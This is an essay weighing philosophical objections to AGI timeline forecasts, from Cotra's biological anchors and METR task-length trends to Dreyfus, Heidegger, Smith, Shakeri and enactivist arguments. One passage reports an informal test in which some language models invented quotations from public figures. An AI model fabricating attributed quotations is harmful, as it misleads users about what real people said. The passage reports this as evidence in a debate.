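# Do AGI timeline forecasts rest on a mistaken picture of the mind? The objections, the replies and the tests

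## What does an AGI timeline assume about minds?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when such a system, under a stated definition, first exists. Forecasters publish timelines because a near date would change plans in research, business and government. Critics, many of them philosophers, argue that the forecasters misunderstand what intelligence is. They hold that only beings that live, feel or inhabit a world are intelligent, and that computers do none of these things, so the forecasts predict the date of something that may never happen.

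Whether that reply succeeds depends on what a forecaster must believe about minds to give a date. Forecasters' assumptions vary a good deal with their methods, and they often need to assume less than the critics suppose.

### How to read a timeline

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), summarised a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its subject was "transformative AI", which Karnofsky took to mean AI that can automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress. The forecast comes down to three numbers:

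| Year | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|
| 2036 | over 10% |
| 2055 | about 50% |
| 2100 | about 80% |

The probabilities are cumulative, so each row includes the one above it. Subtracting each row from the next gives a little under 40% for 2036 to 2055 and about 30% for the rest of the century. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2055. The remaining 20% or so covers both arrival after this century and no arrival ever, without separating them. A critic who thinks that no computer could be generally intelligent would put all of the probability on no arrival ever.

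In July, Rob Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the industry was split between people who think superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) might come in 2028 and people who think it is 15 to 25 years away. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two median forecasts for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers: mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. A later update from the project moved slightly earlier.

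### Functions, computations and quantities

An ontology of mind is a view of what minds are and what sort of thing can have one. The view most friendly to AI is functionalism, which holds that what makes something a mental state is what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and typically leads to wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Nerve cells do that job in people, but a functionalist sees no reason in principle why some other material could not do it.

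Computationalism is the narrower claim that thinking is computation. A functionalist can reject it by holding, for example, that part of a mind's job is to keep a living body going, and that a computer simulating this does not do that job. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed an especially strong version, that manipulating symbols by formal rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. They had in mind word-like symbols that stand for things such as dogs and tails. Present systems, which learn long lists of numbers from data, do not look much like this, but they still compute, so computationalism could be true even if Newell and Simon's version is false.

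Most forecasters don't need to assume either doctrine. The philosopher John Searle distinguished "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, from "weak AI", the claim that it could act intelligently. A forecast of when a system will perform certain tasks depends only on the weak claim.

Forecasters often also assume that intelligence is a quantity of which a system can have more or less. Few of them defend this as a doctrine, and it usually enters their forecasts through the graphs they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, combines about 40 benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single index, and Wiblin says that if he could look at only one number, he would choose this one. But he also points out that nobody has a common scale for "clean" tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result, and "messy" ones such as running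 a shop. He is unsure what it would mean to say that a model had improved by 20% at one and 10% at the other. A forecaster can use such an index without believing that one underlying thing explains it, much as an economist uses a price index. But the forecast does require the index to keep tracking what the forecaster's definition of AGI requires, up to the level of AGI.

### Asking people

In an expert survey, researchers describe a system, usually by the work it could do, ask AI specialists how likely it is to exist by various dates, and report a median or some other average. The procedure includes no theory of how the mind works. A respondent who thinks no machine will ever meet the description can answer zero for every date, and the researchers will pool her answers with everyone else's.

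The method needs a balanced sample of respondents who can picture the described system well enough to have an opinion about it. People who have spent their careers building AI are probably more sympathetic to computationalism than biologists or philosophers are, so the choice of respondents may bias the result on the point in dispute. Organisers can also ask respondents to assume that AGI will arrive and then give a date. Doubters then can't give their main answer, that AGI may never arrive, so the median date is no evidence about whether it will.

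On question platforms such as Metaculus, members of the public make forecasts, which the site combines and later scores against events. Scoring requires a question that a stranger could settle from public evidence, so question writers replace the words "general intelligence" with a list of tests. A forecaster who is convinced that a machine could pass every test without thinking should still forecast the date on which a machine will pass. Her view of what minds are matters only if it tells her something about passing. The question writer, not the forecaster, has to assume that passing amounts to the general ability people care about, or at least goes along with it. The scoring also disadvantages people who believe AGI will never come, because there is no day on which the platform could reward them for that belief.

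### Extending a trend

Other forecasters start from measurements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Wiblin, this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. Forecasters choose a task length that they expect to have important consequences, then extend the trend to estimate when models will reach it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) did this with a doubling time of 170 days. It projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years, at which point AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially, but it expressed little confidence in extending the trend that far. The AI Futures Project uses a method with more steps,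 in which task length helps estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an automated programmer would need. It also gives dates for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Measuring the existing points on such a line requires no theory of how minds work. A task takes a person four hours, for example, and the model either completes it or does not. But to extend the line from software tasks to AGI, the forecaster has to assume that AI progress on the other things people can do will follow the same curve or a similar one, and that general intelligence requires nothing that the measured tasks left untested.

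Wiblin lists some candidates for a missing ingredient. Current models are still much weaker than people at handling situations far from their training data and at learning from few examples. Original insight may be another gap, perhaps because it depends on an internal model of the world that language models are not fully developing. METR's tasks also come from programming, which is probably AI's strongest area. A computer can check automatically whether a program works, and developers can use that check to train the next model. He says it is still unclear to anyone outside the AI companies how much such training improves abilities that nobody can check in this way.

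The recent record somewhat favours the extrapolators. In October 2025 people often said that AI agents, systems that carry out many-step work on their own, would need continual learning or some other major architectural change before they could do significant jobs. Two months later programmers were handing them whole projects, although as far as Wiblin could tell there had been no progress on any of the supposed blockers. This is a reason to be less trusting of confident lists of what AI lacks, at least for software. It is much weaker evidence about messy work, which Wiblin thinks the models still do poorly.

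### Comparing computers with brains

Forecasters who compare computers' processing power with the brain's make a larger claim about minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988 to project human-level AI for around 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with Moravec's forecast. The best-known recent version of the approach is Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the source of the table above.

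Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a neural network to do the hardest things that human brains do. She put the brain's work at the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, elementary steps of arithmetic) per second, with a median of 10¹⁵. She then multiplied by ten, partly to allow for engineered systems being less efficient than evolved ones. A network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have, she estimated, about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. From the observed relation between network size and data she inferred that it would need about 10¹³ training examples. Each example lasts as long as the network must act before it gets meaningful feedback, a period of H seconds that Cotra called the effective horizon. Roughly, then:

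10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 10¹³ examples × H seconds = H × 10²⁹ FLOP

(Her own calculation used whole distributions instead of the medians used here, and came out about ten times higher.) H is the least constrained part. It might be one second for predicting the next word of a text, or a billion seconds, about 32 years, for something like redoing evolution.

Networks of this brain-sized kind, with short, medium or long horizons, got 65% of Cotra's weight. She gave 10% to a network with as many parameters as the human genome has information, 5% to the computation that one brain performs between birth and the age of 32, and 10% to all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution. The last 10% was for none of these being enough. For each year Y she then compared what training would require with what the biggest spender could buy:

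P(Y) = Pr[ R × a(Y) ≤ S(Y) × F(Y) ]

R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, a(Y) is the fraction of R that remains after algorithmic progress, S(Y) is the money available for one training run, and F(Y) is the number of operations a dollar buys. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 for transformative AI itself. Later summaries give dates up to 2055.

This arithmetic assumes two things about minds. The first is that a count of operations can measure whatever the brain contributes to human performance, so that a different material doing enough of them could match it. The second is that training by trial and error can find the right operations. Cotra did not need the network to be conscious or to work the way a brain does, since she used the brain only as a guide to size. Her spare 10% does not really address the philosophers' worry. An explainer from Epoch AI treats it as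 the chance that all the anchors are too low, which is a doubt about how much computation AGI takes, not about whether computation is the right thing to count.

Karnofsky answered the form of this objection that he heard most often, that trained networks recognise patterns but do not truly understand. He doubted that a deep or stable line separates the two, since people's reasoning also tends to break down in unfamiliar contexts. He complained that those who draw the line had not managed to use it to predict which tasks would be hard for AI. Even if some breakthrough is missing, he added, the forecast is too early only if researchers cannot make that breakthrough within the coming decades. He thought the objection might be correct but would not bet on it. Only his doubt about the line is a view of what minds are, and it is close to functionalism.

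AI has progressed faster since 2020 than the model predicted. Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative even before it could do everything else a remote worker does. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), identifies the rate of algorithmic progress as the model's main numerical error. Relying largely on a study of image classifiers, Cotra had assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, whereas the later estimate for frontier AI was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold in the model. When John Crox put the newer figures into a successor model by Tom Davidson, it gave AGI in 2030. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026),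 Cotra judged that software forecasts she had made that January already looked much too conservative.

Her critics had mixed success. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has occurred, though Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist fairly complained that an elaborate model was resting on one or two guesses, but the guess he mainly had in mind, that Moore's law would continue, was not the one that failed. Karnofsky had already conceded most of the particular criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the method as a way to set rough limits.

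So the error that mattered most was about the speed of engineering. It is little evidence for or against Cotra's premise that enough computation, suitably trained, will do what a brain does, because a model can be right about the growth of compute for years before that premise gets its hardest test. Yudkowsky, though hostile to forecasting dates, accepts something similar. He thinks AGI is likely eventually because human brains already solve the problem, so it must be solvable. A critic who believes that a brain does its work only as part of a living animal will answer that this shows only that a living animal can solve it.

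### Performance, status and concept

People mean several things when they deny that a computer could be generally intelligent. Some are making a performance objection, which predicts that machines will fail at some tasks that people can do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, argued that human expertise depends mainly on fast intuitive judgement, which nobody would ever capture in formal rules. If he was right, a machine that runs on such rules should do badly wherever that judgement matters.

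Someone who raises a status objection accepts a program's performance but denies that it is intelligence, understanding or mind. Searle, for example, was willing to suppose that a program acted exactly as a human mind would, but he held that this left open whether it had a mind.

Others object to the concept of general intelligence itself. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Around the same time, Wiblin reports, AI managers were running a real café and shop rather badly. From such uneven results, one might conclude that "general intelligence" refers to many abilities that arrive separately, rather than a single thing that could arrive on a particular date.

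An AGI timeline forecast estimates when a system will first meet some standard of performance, and only a performance objection directly contradicts the claim that such a system will exist. If Dreyfus's conclusion holds for every possible computer, forecasters should assign the probability to "never". If it holds only for present methods, the system will be delayed by however long it takes to find better ones. Searle could be entirely right and the system could still appear in 2035 and take over the work of a laboratory. We would have to be careful what we called it, but the forecast date would still be correct. The concept objection is a good reason to distrust any headline median given without a definition, but accepting it doesn't imply that any particular standard will go unmet, and forecasters can still give a separate date for each definition.

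A status objection can become a performance objection if the critic adds the premise that a system without understanding, feeling or life will eventually fail at something specific. Many critics seem to believe this, but they often don't say what the system would fail at.

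## Does intelligence need a being that cares about its world?

Dreyfus thought machines would be unable to tell what matters in a situation, because nothing matters to a computer. He took his reasons mostly from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose *Being and Time* (1927) describes how people deal with things before they theorise about them.

A carpenter rarely notices her hammer while she is using it, because her attention is on the joint. If the head works loose, she stops to look at the hammer, and only then notices properties such as its weight and its split handle. Heidegger thought that people usually encounter things first as useful or in the way, and only later as objects with properties. The hammer is useful because there are nails to drive, boards to join and people who need houses. Its usefulness also depends on the carpenter having the skills to use it and work that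 can go well or badly for her. Heidegger called this whole condition being-in-the-world, where "in" is closer to involvement, as in "in business", than to location, as in "in a box". He called its basic structure "care", meaning that how a person's life goes is always an issue for her, even if her job bores her.

If Heidegger was right, an engineer who starts with neutral facts and then labels some as important is working in the wrong order. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) held that people experience objects as already connected and full of meaning. He saw no reason to believe that people first take in isolated facts.

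### Four assumptions of early AI

Dreyfus argued that AI researchers took four hypotheses for granted. He thought only successful programs could support any of them, and in 1972 he saw few such programs.

Dreyfus disputed the biological assumption, which holds that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with neurons or something like them as its on/off switches. The assumption was natural because a neuron either fires or doesn't, but he pointed out that this does not make the brain digital. If the rate of firing carries the information, the brain is working with a continuous quantity, as an analogue device does. He could also cite neuroscientists who had already stopped thinking of neurons as switches.

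The psychological assumption is that the mind follows formal rules for handling bits of information, and that a program can therefore serve as a theory of thinking. Dreyfus thought the assumption owed much of its appeal to an ambiguity in the word "information". In everyday speech, information has meaning, but in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory it measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities, and a nonsensical message can contain as much of it as a meaningful one. People obviously process information in the everyday sense, but it doesn't follow that they process it in Shannon's.

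The epistemological assumption is that formal rules could capture everything people know. It is harder to refute, because someone who holds it can admit that people don't have such rules in their heads and claim only that a computer following the rules would behave as people do.

Dreyfus considered the ontological assumption the deepest of the four. It is a claim about the world rather than the mind, and it holds that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour breaks down into definite facts, each independent of the others and the same in every situation. He traced the idea back through the philosopher Leibniz, who wanted an alphabet of human thoughts, and found its purest form in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which describes the world as made up of atomic facts and which Wittgenstein himself later severely criticised. Dreyfus thought AI researchers had inherited the idea without noticing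 that it was optional. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. He thought a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence, and told anyone unconvinced to multiply by ten.

Dreyfus objected to the counting itself. To recognise a chair, he said, is to understand how it relates to other objects and to people, which involves the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired. A programmer could write these down as further facts, but tiredness makes sense only in relation to work and rest, and furniture only in relation to homes and guests. So she never reaches facts that can be understood on their own.

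### Choosing a present

In practice this becomes the relevance problem, which is how to pick out what matters in a situation without checking everything. Philosophers often call it the frame problem, although that name first referred to a narrower puzzle about which facts a program should update after something changes.

Suppose a program has to choose a leaving present for a colleague. The programmer's first rule is to find out what she likes and buy it. She likes wine, so the program chooses a bottle, but she stopped drinking in March. The programmer adds an exception for people who have stopped drinking. Then he needs exceptions for things she already owns, for presents expensive enough to embarrass her, and for jokes that would be funny from a friend but insulting from a manager. The bigger problem is that every rule holds only in some situations, so the program needs further rules for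 recognising those situations. It has to detect, for example, that this is a happy retirement and not a dismissal that everybody is being polite about, and the rules for detecting that have exceptions too.

Ignoring irrelevant facts is just as hard. The colour of the colleague's front door doesn't matter unless the present is something like a wreath, which hangs on the door. To leave the colour out, the program must either check whether it matters or follow a rule about when to skip doors, and someone has to write down when that rule applies.

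A fast computer could check each of Minsky's million facts, but it would also have to check combinations of them. The colleague's taste for wine, for example, misleads the program only in combination with what happened in March. A million facts form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. Dreyfus doubted that people had ever solved this problem, or needed to. He suspected that it arises only for someone who has first divided the world into separate facts.

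Dreyfus took his more general argument from Wittgenstein's later work. If all sensible behaviour consists in following rules, then applying a rule sensibly requires another rule, and so on for ever. Since people do manage to choose presents, the regress must stop somewhere. For Wittgenstein, it stops when the practical situation makes it obvious what to do. Dreyfus argued that a computer is not in a situation, so it has to stop at data that need no interpretation, such as holes in a punched card. The epistemological assumption therefore depends on the ontological one, because rules can capture everything people know only if they rest on facts that mean the same in every situation.

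Dreyfus conceded that a full refutation would need an argument that the world contains no such facts. His discussion of the chair makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Dreyfus himself used presents as an example, in a passage that appears in Components' *Building Heideggerian AI*, an essay on language models. He wrote that knowing what a gift is isn't factual knowledge separate from the skill of giving one. A person who grew up giving and receiving presents just sees that the bottle is wrong.

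### Heideggerian AI and the first step fallacy

By the 1980s some AI researchers accepted much of this and tried to build machines accordingly. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made robots that had no internal model of their surroundings and reacted to what they sensed. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game. It represented things by their role for the player, as in "the bee that is chasing me", rather than by their position on the screen.

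Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, credited these researchers with dropping the internal model but thought they had avoided the relevance problem without solving it. Brooks's robots responded to features their designers had picked out, and Agre and Chapman had fixed Pengi's roles in advance. Neither system learned, so experience could not change what counted as relevant. Dreyfus had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work. In Freeman's model, learning reshapes the activity of a whole brain region, so that a hungry rabbit immediately perceives the smell of a carrot as food. But Dreyfus thought a model of the brain would pick out what matters to people only if it came with a cultural background and a model of a body much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving. He saw no realistic chance that anyone would supply all that.

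This argument leaves open the possibility of artificial intelligence. In 1972 Dreyfus allowed that one could in principle build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being, and he confined his doubts to digital computers. By 2007 those doubts were partly about how much of a person one would have to simulate. A forecaster could represent them as a very late date, without putting all of the probability on "never".

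Dreyfus's direct argument against timelines is that they rest on the "first step fallacy", a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Researchers like to call an early success a first step, which implies that they are on a path that ends at the goal. Dreyfus said that climbing a hill gives you no assurance that you will reach the sky if you keep going. In 2012, writing against predictions of superintelligent machines, he concluded that there was no reason to believe researchers were making progress towards AI. He added that AI might not even be possible, in which case it would make no sense to talk of getting gradually closer.

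The fallacy is real, and anyone who extends a graph of programming tasks to read off a date for AGI can fairly be accused of it. The objection is weaker against a forecast that the same trend will continue for another year or two. A forecaster who publishes probabilities is not claiming certainty, and whether continued success should raise her probabilities depends on where the critic thinks progress will stop. If he named a limit and machines have passed it, he has lost some credibility. If he always places the limit just above the latest result, no amount of progress can count against him, but he has also given her no reason to expect progress to stop. Failure can mislead too. Dreyfus put great weight on the stagnation of AI in the 1960s, which turned out to be a poor guide to what other methods would do.

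### Giving a damn

John Haugeland, whom Dreyfus thanked for his help with the 1972 book, gave the objection its best-known wording. In a 1979 paper on language, he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. Ordinary stories involve guilt, embarrassment and self-respect, and Haugeland held that only a being that cares about who it is can care about such things, and so only such a being can really read. The manager's joke present humiliates the colleague because she has a standing to lose. Haugeland's argument could mean that a program would get the story wrong, or that it could get everything right and still not have read it. Language models now explain quite competently why such a present would be humiliating, so a defender of Haugeland is probably better off making the second claim.

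Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist influenced by Haugeland, developed the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished judgment from reckoning, the kind of calculation computers already excel at. Someone who exercises judgment knows the difference between the world and her description of it, is committed to getting the world right, and takes responsibility for what she does as a result. If the colleague's file says "likes wine", a buyer who merely reckons will order a bottle, while one with judgment will wonder whether the file is still correct, because the colleague matters and not the file. Smith thought neural networks had improved on symbolic AI because they don't require anyone to divide the world into neat objects beforehand, but he denied that they, or any proposal he knew of, would lead to judgment.

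Invented quotations are a good example of what worried Smith. Components asked several language models for quotations from public figures about random objects, such as the tennis player Roger Federer on pen holders. Claude always answered that it knew of none, and Llama nearly always did. Gemini said that no such quotation existed. GPT-4o usually made one up, and o1-preview, which OpenAI was then advertising as its strongest reasoner, did worse than older models from other companies. This was an informal test of models from 2024, and the rates will have changed. But on Smith's account none of these models cares about the truth, so a lack of care cannot explain why some invented quotations and others didn't. The difference presumably comes from how their developers trained them. If so, developers can reduce this failure without building a machine that cares about anything.

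### Does the argument reach neural networks?

The 1972 book already exempted neural networks from its criticism. Dreyfus remarked that the brain might be a large array of randomly connected neurons, like the early learning networks called perceptrons. A computer could simulate such an array, but the simulation would not be the kind of rule-following program that Simon and Minsky had in mind. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, described two opposed visions dating from the early 1950s, one of building minds out of symbols and logic and the other of modelling the brain. Dreyfus later thought that neural networks seemed to undermine the belief that one needs a theory of a domain to act intelligently in it. Components concludes that deep learning has vindicated him, because engineers gave up writing rules for recognising strawberries and instead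 showed the network many strawberries.

Modern language models do something similar with relevance. In a transformer, the design behind most of them, the network represents each word (or piece of a word) by lists of numbers. Three of these matter here: a query q, a key k and a value v. When the network processes word i, it gives every word j that it can draw on a weight:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

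Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and m runs over all the available words. The better a query matches a key, the larger the weight, and the weights for each word i add up to one. The network then replaces its representation of word i using the weighted sum of the values:

Σⱼ weight(i, j) × vⱼ

Engineers call this operation attention. The queries, keys and values come from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to predict text better. Suppose the text reads "She stopped drinking in March, so for her leaving present we bought her a". The network can give the words about drinking a high weight and make "bottle" an unlikely continuation. Engineers don't have to write a rule about people who have stopped drinking, or another about when that rule applies, because the same arithmetic runs over every text.

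This exposes a weak step in Dreyfus's argument about ontology. He inferred that, because computers take in discrete data, they must treat the world as a collection of discrete facts. A digital photograph of a chair is a list of numbers, but none of those numbers is a fact about chairs, and a network that recognises chairs from pixels need not store a list of facts about sitting. We can accept that the regress stops at data that need no interpretation without assuming that those data are the basic units of human knowledge. Even if Dreyfus is right that a chair makes sense only in context, a network can respond to context too.

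The brothers' better objection to networks was that any finite set of examples fits many patterns. A network shown a thousand successful presents, for example, might learn that people like shiny paper. To generalise as a person would, they suggested, it might need a human-like body with human needs and emotions. This performance objection implies that networks without bodies will draw conclusions that strike people as bizarre, and they sometimes do. But training on vast amounts of human writing has given them much of the human sense of what resembles what, and the brothers' argument gave little reason to expect that.

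### Optimisation as an ontology

In *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), Heman Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, accepts that attention appears to find the relevant features without a regress of rules, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what computers would do, at chess for instance. But he argues that machine learning has replaced symbolic AI's mistaken ontology, which treated the world as a set of facts, with another that treats it as something to optimise. Relevance becomes closeness in a space of numbers. Since the attention weights have to add up to one, everything competes on a single scale, and Shakeri concludes that the network excludes whatever cannot be compared. A promise to a dying parent and a discount at the wine shop, for example, would both have to enter the calculation as weights. He connects this with what Heidegger called enframing, the modern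 habit of encountering everything as a resource to order and use.

The weakness in this argument is that we can infer little about a system's behaviour from one step of its calculation. A network that compares everything internally can still produce a flat refusal to break the promise. The same seems to be true of brains. Dreyfus himself quoted a description of synapses as adding up the signals that reach them, and nobody takes this to show that people can't keep promises. Shakeri says he is drawing parallels between the mathematics and Heidegger's concepts, not equating them, so he could accept this point, but the mathematics would then give him little support.

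Shakeri gives the example of a model that minimises squared error and so predicts the average outcome. If half the people in an office give 10 pounds towards a present and the other half give 90, the model predicts 50, which nobody gives. He sees this as reducing different possibilities to one. He acknowledges that engineers can fix this with a network that predicts both groups separately, but replies that the network is still calculating. Fixing the false prediction leaves his objection exactly as strong as before, so the false prediction can't really have been what he objected to.

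Shakeri argues that machines lack care. They don't face death, so nothing is at stake for them, and he says AGI research rests on a "category error" that confuses calculating with caring. He considers the reply that animals may also be optimisers, since the neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that brains work by minimising prediction error. Shakeri answers that a zebra minimises error while living a life it can lose, whereas a network has nothing beyond the number it minimises. He adds that this difference is "not a capability gap" that better algorithms could close. If we take him at his word, this is a status objection, like Searle's, and doesn't rule out any level of performance by a machine.

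But he doesn't keep to this. Image generators sometimes draw trousers with three legs. Shakeri says this is because they inhabit no world in which trousers are for wearing, and that more data or larger networks will not in principle fix it. He relies on work by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, who found that simple image generators assemble patches that match their neighbours without forming a sensible whole. When a generator also had attention layers, its images still closely resembled the patchwork (a median r² of about 0.77), but coherent objects emerged. Adding attention layers therefore helped with the fault that Shakeri blames on the lack of a world, without giving the generator anything to care about.

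Shakeri also says that an AI system cannot recognise when it ought not to be optimising. One of his cases is a hospital algorithm that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. This is weak evidence about what machines can do, because a program that only ranks patients has no way to object, whereas a language model can write an objection. Shakeri could reply that the model is still optimising while it writes, and he may be right, but then he would no longer be predicting that AI systems will fail to object. He admits that people and institutions often chase bad targets too, but says that people can feel that something is wrong. If people often fail to act on that feeling, comparing their results with those of AI systems may not reveal the difference.

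For the same reason, he insists that a person must make any decision with irreversible consequences, since only someone who can suffer from a mistake has anything at stake. This is a view about who ought to decide, and a hospital could ignore it.

A Heideggerian who wants to change a forecast needs to claim that caring affects performance. People who care how something turns out tend to keep checking on it. They notice when an instruction has stopped making sense, and they sometimes drop the plan. If only caring can produce this behaviour, machines should keep failing at long, untidy work in which the aims shift along the way, such as running a shop, even while they improve at tasks with a fixed goal. This would be a performance objection that could be tested on such work. But Dreyfus, Smith and Shakeri don't show that only caring could produce the behaviour, and a trained habit of checking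 might be enough.

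## Does intelligence need a living body?

Dreyfus and Haugeland thought that nothing matters to a computer, but their examples of things that matter to people came mostly from human culture, such as tools, stories and reputations. Enactivists trace mattering to something much simpler, an organism's need to keep itself alive. Their name comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They held that a living thing "enacts" its world, meaning that its needs and activities help determine what there is for it to perceive. If enactivists are right, a machine would need something like a metabolism before anything could matter to it.

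### Staying alive

The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its chemistry produces both the molecules that carry out the chemistry and the membrane that holds them together. If the process stops, the bacterium falls apart. Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana used the word autopoiesis for the way a living system continuously makes and maintains its own parts and boundary, which a car engine does not do.

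Because the bacterium exists only while it keeps producing itself, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. Enactivists see this as the beginning of goals and meaning. Self-production alone doesn't fully account for them, though, because a system could keep going until it stopped without ever treating one situation as worse than another. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to detect a drift towards the limits of survival and counteract it. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such additions as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, and perhaps departures from it.

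This gives enactivists an answer to the relevance problem. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and an organism's needs and body determine which resemblances matter to it. The psychologist James Gibson's term for what matters in this way is "affordances", the possibilities for action that something offers a particular agent. A chair, for example, offers a seat to a person and a scratching post to a cat.

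### Goals from outside

Programs also pursue goals, so enactivists have to explain what programs lack. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and where its standards come from. An image classifier trained on labelled pictures can't judge its own answers, because people supply the labels. A thermostat can track its distance from a target, but a person chooses the target. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards whether a whole course of action went well, including its delayed effects. Yet a programmer still writes the rule that gives out the rewards. Some researchers build programs that reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, but Rafiee and Sutton think no system yet has standards that arise from its own organisation.

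In this sense a chess program has no goals of its own. Losing doesn't harm it, and if the programmer starts rewarding draws instead of wins, it will play for draws. But as long as wins are rewarded, it will still beat us at chess. Employees also take many of their goals from other people. So where a goal comes from may matter a great deal to what a system is without affecting how well it works.

The enactive account of value is also hard to extend from bacteria to people. People fast for political causes and lose sleep over theorems, and the need to survive doesn't explain why they care about one theorem rather than another. Barrett examined the account and concluded that it leaves the nature of value unclear. An enactivist can reply that people maintain habits, identities and ways of life as well as bodies. That seems plausible, but if maintaining a way of life can give someone values, it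 is less obvious why a metabolism is necessary.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept that a hammer gets its purpose from its users, while the parts of an organism serve the organism's own continued existence. But they treat this difference as one sign of agency among several, and deny that it alone could separate every organism from every possible machine.

### Uses that nobody can list

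Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, turned the biology into an argument that computers will fail at something. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but people also use one to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts. We can reconstruct their argument as follows:

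1. A generally intelligent system must be able to improvise, which requires finding affordances that are new to it.
2. Nobody can list every use of an object in advance, or deduce each use from the others.
3. An algorithm works in a space of objects, properties and relations fixed in advance, and can reach only what follows from these or combines them.
4. So an algorithm cannot find affordances that were not already in its space, at least implicitly.
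5. So no algorithm is generally intelligent, and AGI is impossible while AI consists of algorithms.

The second premise is that a screwdriver's uses are indefinite, not that they are infinite. Someone who knows that an engine block will hold down paper can't deduce from that that it will open a coconut, because the first use depends on its weight and the second on its hard corners. Roli and his co-authors compare a program's possibilities to Lego. The bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways, but all of them depend on how the manufacturer shaped the bricks. If a child also has scissors and sticky tape, nobody can list all the parts any more.

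They think a robot would be no better off. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut using only an engine block. It may discover, by moving at random, that the block is hard and sharp and that the block can slide to the left. It can't tell that the first discovery will help and the second won't. If success takes several such steps, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer until the nut breaks.

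### Is the space really fixed?

The third premise fits an automated planner, the argument's main example. A programmer supplies the objects, their properties and the effects of each action, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the programmer leaves out the fact that hard corners break shells, the planner will never find a way to crack a coconut.

It fits a language model much less well. The designers do fix a vocabulary, of perhaps 50,000 pieces of text, but a passage of 100 pieces can then take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. These include a description of every use of a screwdriver that anyone will ever explain in a passage of that length, even uses that nobody has thought of yet. The space is therefore fixed in advance without excluding any of these uses. Step 4 requires the designers to have fixed the uses themselves, and choosing a vocabulary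 doesn't do that.

Almost all of those passages are gibberish, so the model still has to find a good one. Whether it can depends on how well it searches and what it has learned. Its training text describes many people improvising with many objects, and the model could have learned from these descriptions why hardness matters to someone with a coconut. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can extend this to unfamiliar cases, because the fixed vocabulary doesn't settle the question.

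The paper also claims that all algorithms work deductively. Each step of a computation does follow from the previous one by a rule, but the result need not follow logically from the input. A spam filter applies such rules to an email, yet its verdict is a guess and is sometimes wrong. A machine can therefore arrive by strict rules at an idea about engine blocks that nobody could have deduced from the facts about them.

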